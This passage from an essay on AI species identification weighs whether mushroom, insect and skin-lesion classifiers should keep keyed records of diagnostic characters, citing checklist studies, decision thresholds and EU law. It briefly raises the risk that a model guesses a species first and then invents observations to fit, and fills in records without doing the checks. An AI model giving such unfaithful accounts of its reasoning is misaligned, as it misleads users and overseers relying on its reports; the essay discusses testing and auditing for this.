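Human experts often couldn't give faithful reasons either, since they too may recognise a specimen first and list its features afterwards. If society accepts this from people, asking more of a machine may seem unfair.

Requiring experts to follow a rule can also make their judgments worse. In 1998, Argenziano and colleagues published a seven-point checklist for judging pigmented skin lesions under magnification. Three features, such as a blue-white veil, score two points each, four others score one each, and a total of three or more suggests melanoma. The checklist detected 95% of melanomas and cleared 75% of harmless lesions, while experts who judged the overall pattern detected 91% and cleared 90%.

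Which method is better depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions. If one in ten lesions is a melanoma, using the checklist instead of the experts' judgement catches 40 more melanomas per 10,000 lesions but leads doctors to suspect 1,350 more harmless ones. If one in fifty is a melanoma, it catches only 8 more and leads doctors to suspect 1,470 more harmless ones. Someone who considered a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary removal would choose the checklist at the higher rate and the experts' judgement at the lower one.

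One version of the requirement would accept an identification only if the written reasons had produced it. The comparison with experts does rule out that version, because ISPM 27 does not require this of taxonomists.

But this doesn't excuse an AI from keeping a record. The taxonomist at the border is an expert too, and must still supply photographs and results. An expert who holds the mushroom can smell it, cut it, dig for its base and refuse to name it. Colleagues may know from years of work which groups the expert finds difficult. An AI assistant may have only one photograph, and its developer may have changed the model last week, so its track record may not apply to the current version.

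Experts also make their mistakes one specimen at a time, whereas a model that serves millions of people can repeat a mistake wherever a species grows. It could do so because of a single false association, such as linking a poisonous mushroom in one region with an edible one found elsewhere. That is a good reason to test an AI's explanations for faithfulness, even though nobody tests an expert's. These tests can be run on the system before its release, so the record for each specimen need only justify the name.

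### Letting the requirement depend on the case

A third position is that the demand for a record should vary with the identification. It should increase with the harm a mistake could do and with the chance of observing the characters that determine the name, and decrease if someone can make a better check before acting.

The cost of a mistake determines how sure a person needs to be. Suppose a meal of wild mushrooms has a benefit B, a poisoning does harm L, and p is the chance that the mushrooms are poisonous. Eating them is worthwhile on average only if

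(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

If a poisoning is 10,000 times as bad as a missed meal, the risk of poisoning, p, must be below about one in 10,000. In the earlier invented example, the best check of diagnostic characters left about one name in 172 wrong. Even if only a tenth of those wrong names were given to poisonous species, the risk would be about one in 1,700, almost six times that limit.

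When mistakes do little harm, the work of keeping a record may outweigh its benefits. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* found that the app Flora Incognita correctly named 79.2% of plants in a Canadian test. That is below the range for experts, but a botanist can check a sample of the app's names and correct the survey afterwards. A walker who wants to know a flower's name can accept the risk of being wrong.

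Some high-stakes decisions leave no time to work through an identification key. The scoping review *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management* tested a snake identification app on 24 photographs. The app named two snakes correctly and wrongly called ten nonvenomous. A record with eight questions would not make such an app suitable for someone who has just been bitten. That person should go to a hospital without waiting to identify the snake.

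Mushroom identification is the best case for a keyed record. The identifying features of mushrooms are published, the forager usually has the specimen, and several of the features that separate deadly species from edible ones can be checked without a laboratory. The photograph is often inadequate, and Public Citizen notes that smell, bruising and the material on which the mushroom grows may also matter. The record would show which of these nobody had examined.

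A keyed record still wouldn't make a beginner's meal safe, because the calculation above requires more certainty than a beginner with an app can reach, and buttons may have no usable characters at all. Some countries offer a better check. French pharmacists and mycological associations examine foragers' finds, and Tox Info Suisse's *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox* (2026) describes Switzerland's official inspection points as the only safe way to have mushrooms identified. An app should not replace such an inspection, but it could help foragers prepare by telling them to bring the whole mushroom, including its base.

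A complete record is worth the effort when quarantine inspectors find a bark beetle in a shipment. The beetle's characters are stable, the specimen keeps for years, and the two parties involved have opposing interests. Both kinds of mistake are expensive, because a missed pest may spread through a country's forests and a false alarm may stop harmless goods. An AI could sort photographs and suggest where to look, but a specialist should confirm the spines on the beetle itself.

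A larva doesn't have the wing cases used to identify an adult, so if the inspector finds one, the laboratory may need to compare a stretch of its DNA with sequences from specimens that experts have identified. This comparison can fail if the reference collection lacks the species or contains a misidentified specimen. But DNA is a separate kind of evidence, so misreading the spines can't affect it.

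The case for requiring a keyed record is weakest for skin lesions. Dermatologists use named features, but they don't always agree about whether a lesion shows them, and no published set of couplets separates every melanoma from every mole. A classifier forced to use these features might lose information that helps patients. The thorough testing London demands should therefore come first, and named features can be added if they improve decisions.

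The doctor also doesn't need a definite diagnosis before acting. If a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary removal, then by the same reasoning as for the mushroom, removal is the better choice whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope. For this decision, an AI that reports a well-tested probability may be more useful than one that reports a diagnosis with reasons.

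Even a pathologist can't always settle what a lesion is. In a 2017 study by Elmore and colleagues, 187 US pathologists examined slides of pigmented lesions. They agreed with an expert panel on 92% of the most clearly harmless cases but on only 25% to 43% of those in the middle of the scale. Some lesions have no agreed name, and a record that required a single diagnosis would hide this.

### What European law requires

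The right to explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It does not cover people who ask for the name of a mushroom. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit too poor.

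The Court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to show that information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy.

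The words "actually applied" bring the ruling close to requiring that explanations be faithful. A plausible account of how a sensible lender might have judged the woman would not be enough. The Court's suggestion about different data also resembles experiments in which researchers change a stated feature and check whether the answer changes. But the ruling concerns the use of personal data, so it does not apply to identifying a beetle.

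The GDPR could apply to a photograph of someone's skin. The right the Court interpreted covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it would not normally apply if a doctor really examined the patient and made the diagnosis. In an earlier case about credit scores, C-634/21, the Court treated the score itself as the decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. A clinic might therefore still have to explain a classifier's results if its doctors merely signed them.

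Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision, rather than the AI's developer, must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to provide a record of every feature.

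The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring staff, assessing credit and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It doesn't include apps that identify mushrooms or laboratory tools that identify insects, and its entry on border control concerns only people.

An AI that diagnoses skin lesions can also count as high-risk by another route, because the Act as adopted in 2024 includes AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. These devices fall under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't apply to them. Developers of high-risk systems must design them to log events automatically, give users enough information to interpret the output, and allow for human oversight. The log could include a keyed record, but the Act doesn't require one.

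The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so a person who invoked it before December 2027 might not succeed.

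| Tool | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 of the AI Act | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom app | No | No | No |
| Insect identification for plant health | No | No | No |
| Diagnosis of skin lesions | Only if the decision is in effect automated | Normally no | From August 2028, if it is a medical device that needs outside approval |

The forager may have a stronger legal claim after an injury than before one. Public Citizen wants businesses to be liable for harm caused by their identification tools, and wants to stop them from disclaiming that liability in the small print. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. Courts will have to decide whether a single misidentification makes an app defective, especially if the app also displayed a warning.

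### What a workable requirement would contain

Whether a record is required should depend on how the identification will be used, because the same assistant may name a mushroom for a photographer and for a cook. The requirement could apply when a developer offers identification for decisions about eating, medical care or official pest control, or when a user makes clear that such a decision depends on the answer. Someone who only wants to label a photograph would not need a record.

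The record should contain the evidence as well as the conclusion. For each character, it would include the question, the state observed, the part of the photograph or specimen that shows it, and whether a person or a model made the observation. It would also list the versions of the key and the model, and the species considered, so that a reader could see if a local look-alike was missing. It should also include the character that separates the proposed species from its most dangerous alternative.

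In the Doubao mushroom case, that character would have been the colour of the spore print. The record would have listed it as "not observed" and kept both names. The user would then have seen the names of an edible and a poisonous species, with an instruction to take a spore print or consult an expert, instead of an edible name followed by a warning.

Every system under the requirement should be allowed to answer "cannot be determined", stop at a genus, return several species or state which observation is missing. Regulators would have to protect this option against commercial pressure because, as Public Citizen observes, users may regard an app that gives a vague answer as broken. A developer whose app always produces a name may attract more customers than one whose app withholds a name when a photograph taken from above shows too little to identify the species.

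Developers could also abuse the right to decline to name a specimen, since an app that never names anything makes no wrong identifications but is useless. They should therefore publish both the share of specimens their system names and the share of those names that are correct. If a system names 300 of 1,000 mushrooms and gets 297 of them right, its coverage is 30% and its accuracy is 99%. Developers should measure both on ordinary users' photographs, including photographs of look-alikes that grow where the app is sold. The most important number is how often the system identifies a dangerous species as a harmless one.

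Someone other than the model should confirm the decisive character, in case the model guessed the species first and then chose answers to fit. The forager could do this for a mushroom, while a second specialist could check a quarantine insect by examining the specimen without knowing the proposed name.

Developers should also run the tests for back-filled answers before release and after each major change. The tests can show that a system often invents observations, which would be reason enough to keep it off the market for this purpose, but they can't prove that a particular record is faithful.

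A requirement could still turn into paperwork, as may have happened with surgical checklists. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues later studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, mostly in response to a government policy. The death rate there had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals had less room for improvement, but a common explanation is that staff can fill in a checklist without carrying out the checks.

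An AI can fill in a form even more easily than a tired surgeon can, so regulators should judge the requirement by the errors it catches, not by the number of complete records. An auditor could insert records with a known mistake, such as a white spore print described as pink, and count how many the reviewers reject. The auditor should also include correct records. If reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the record isn't protecting anyone, and the regulator should change or drop the requirement.

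Developers should be able to use an opaque model if it is clearly more accurate than any model with readable features and a stronger check follows before anyone takes an irreversible step. A skin classifier could qualify if a biopsy follows, but a foraging app could not if users eat what it identifies without another check.
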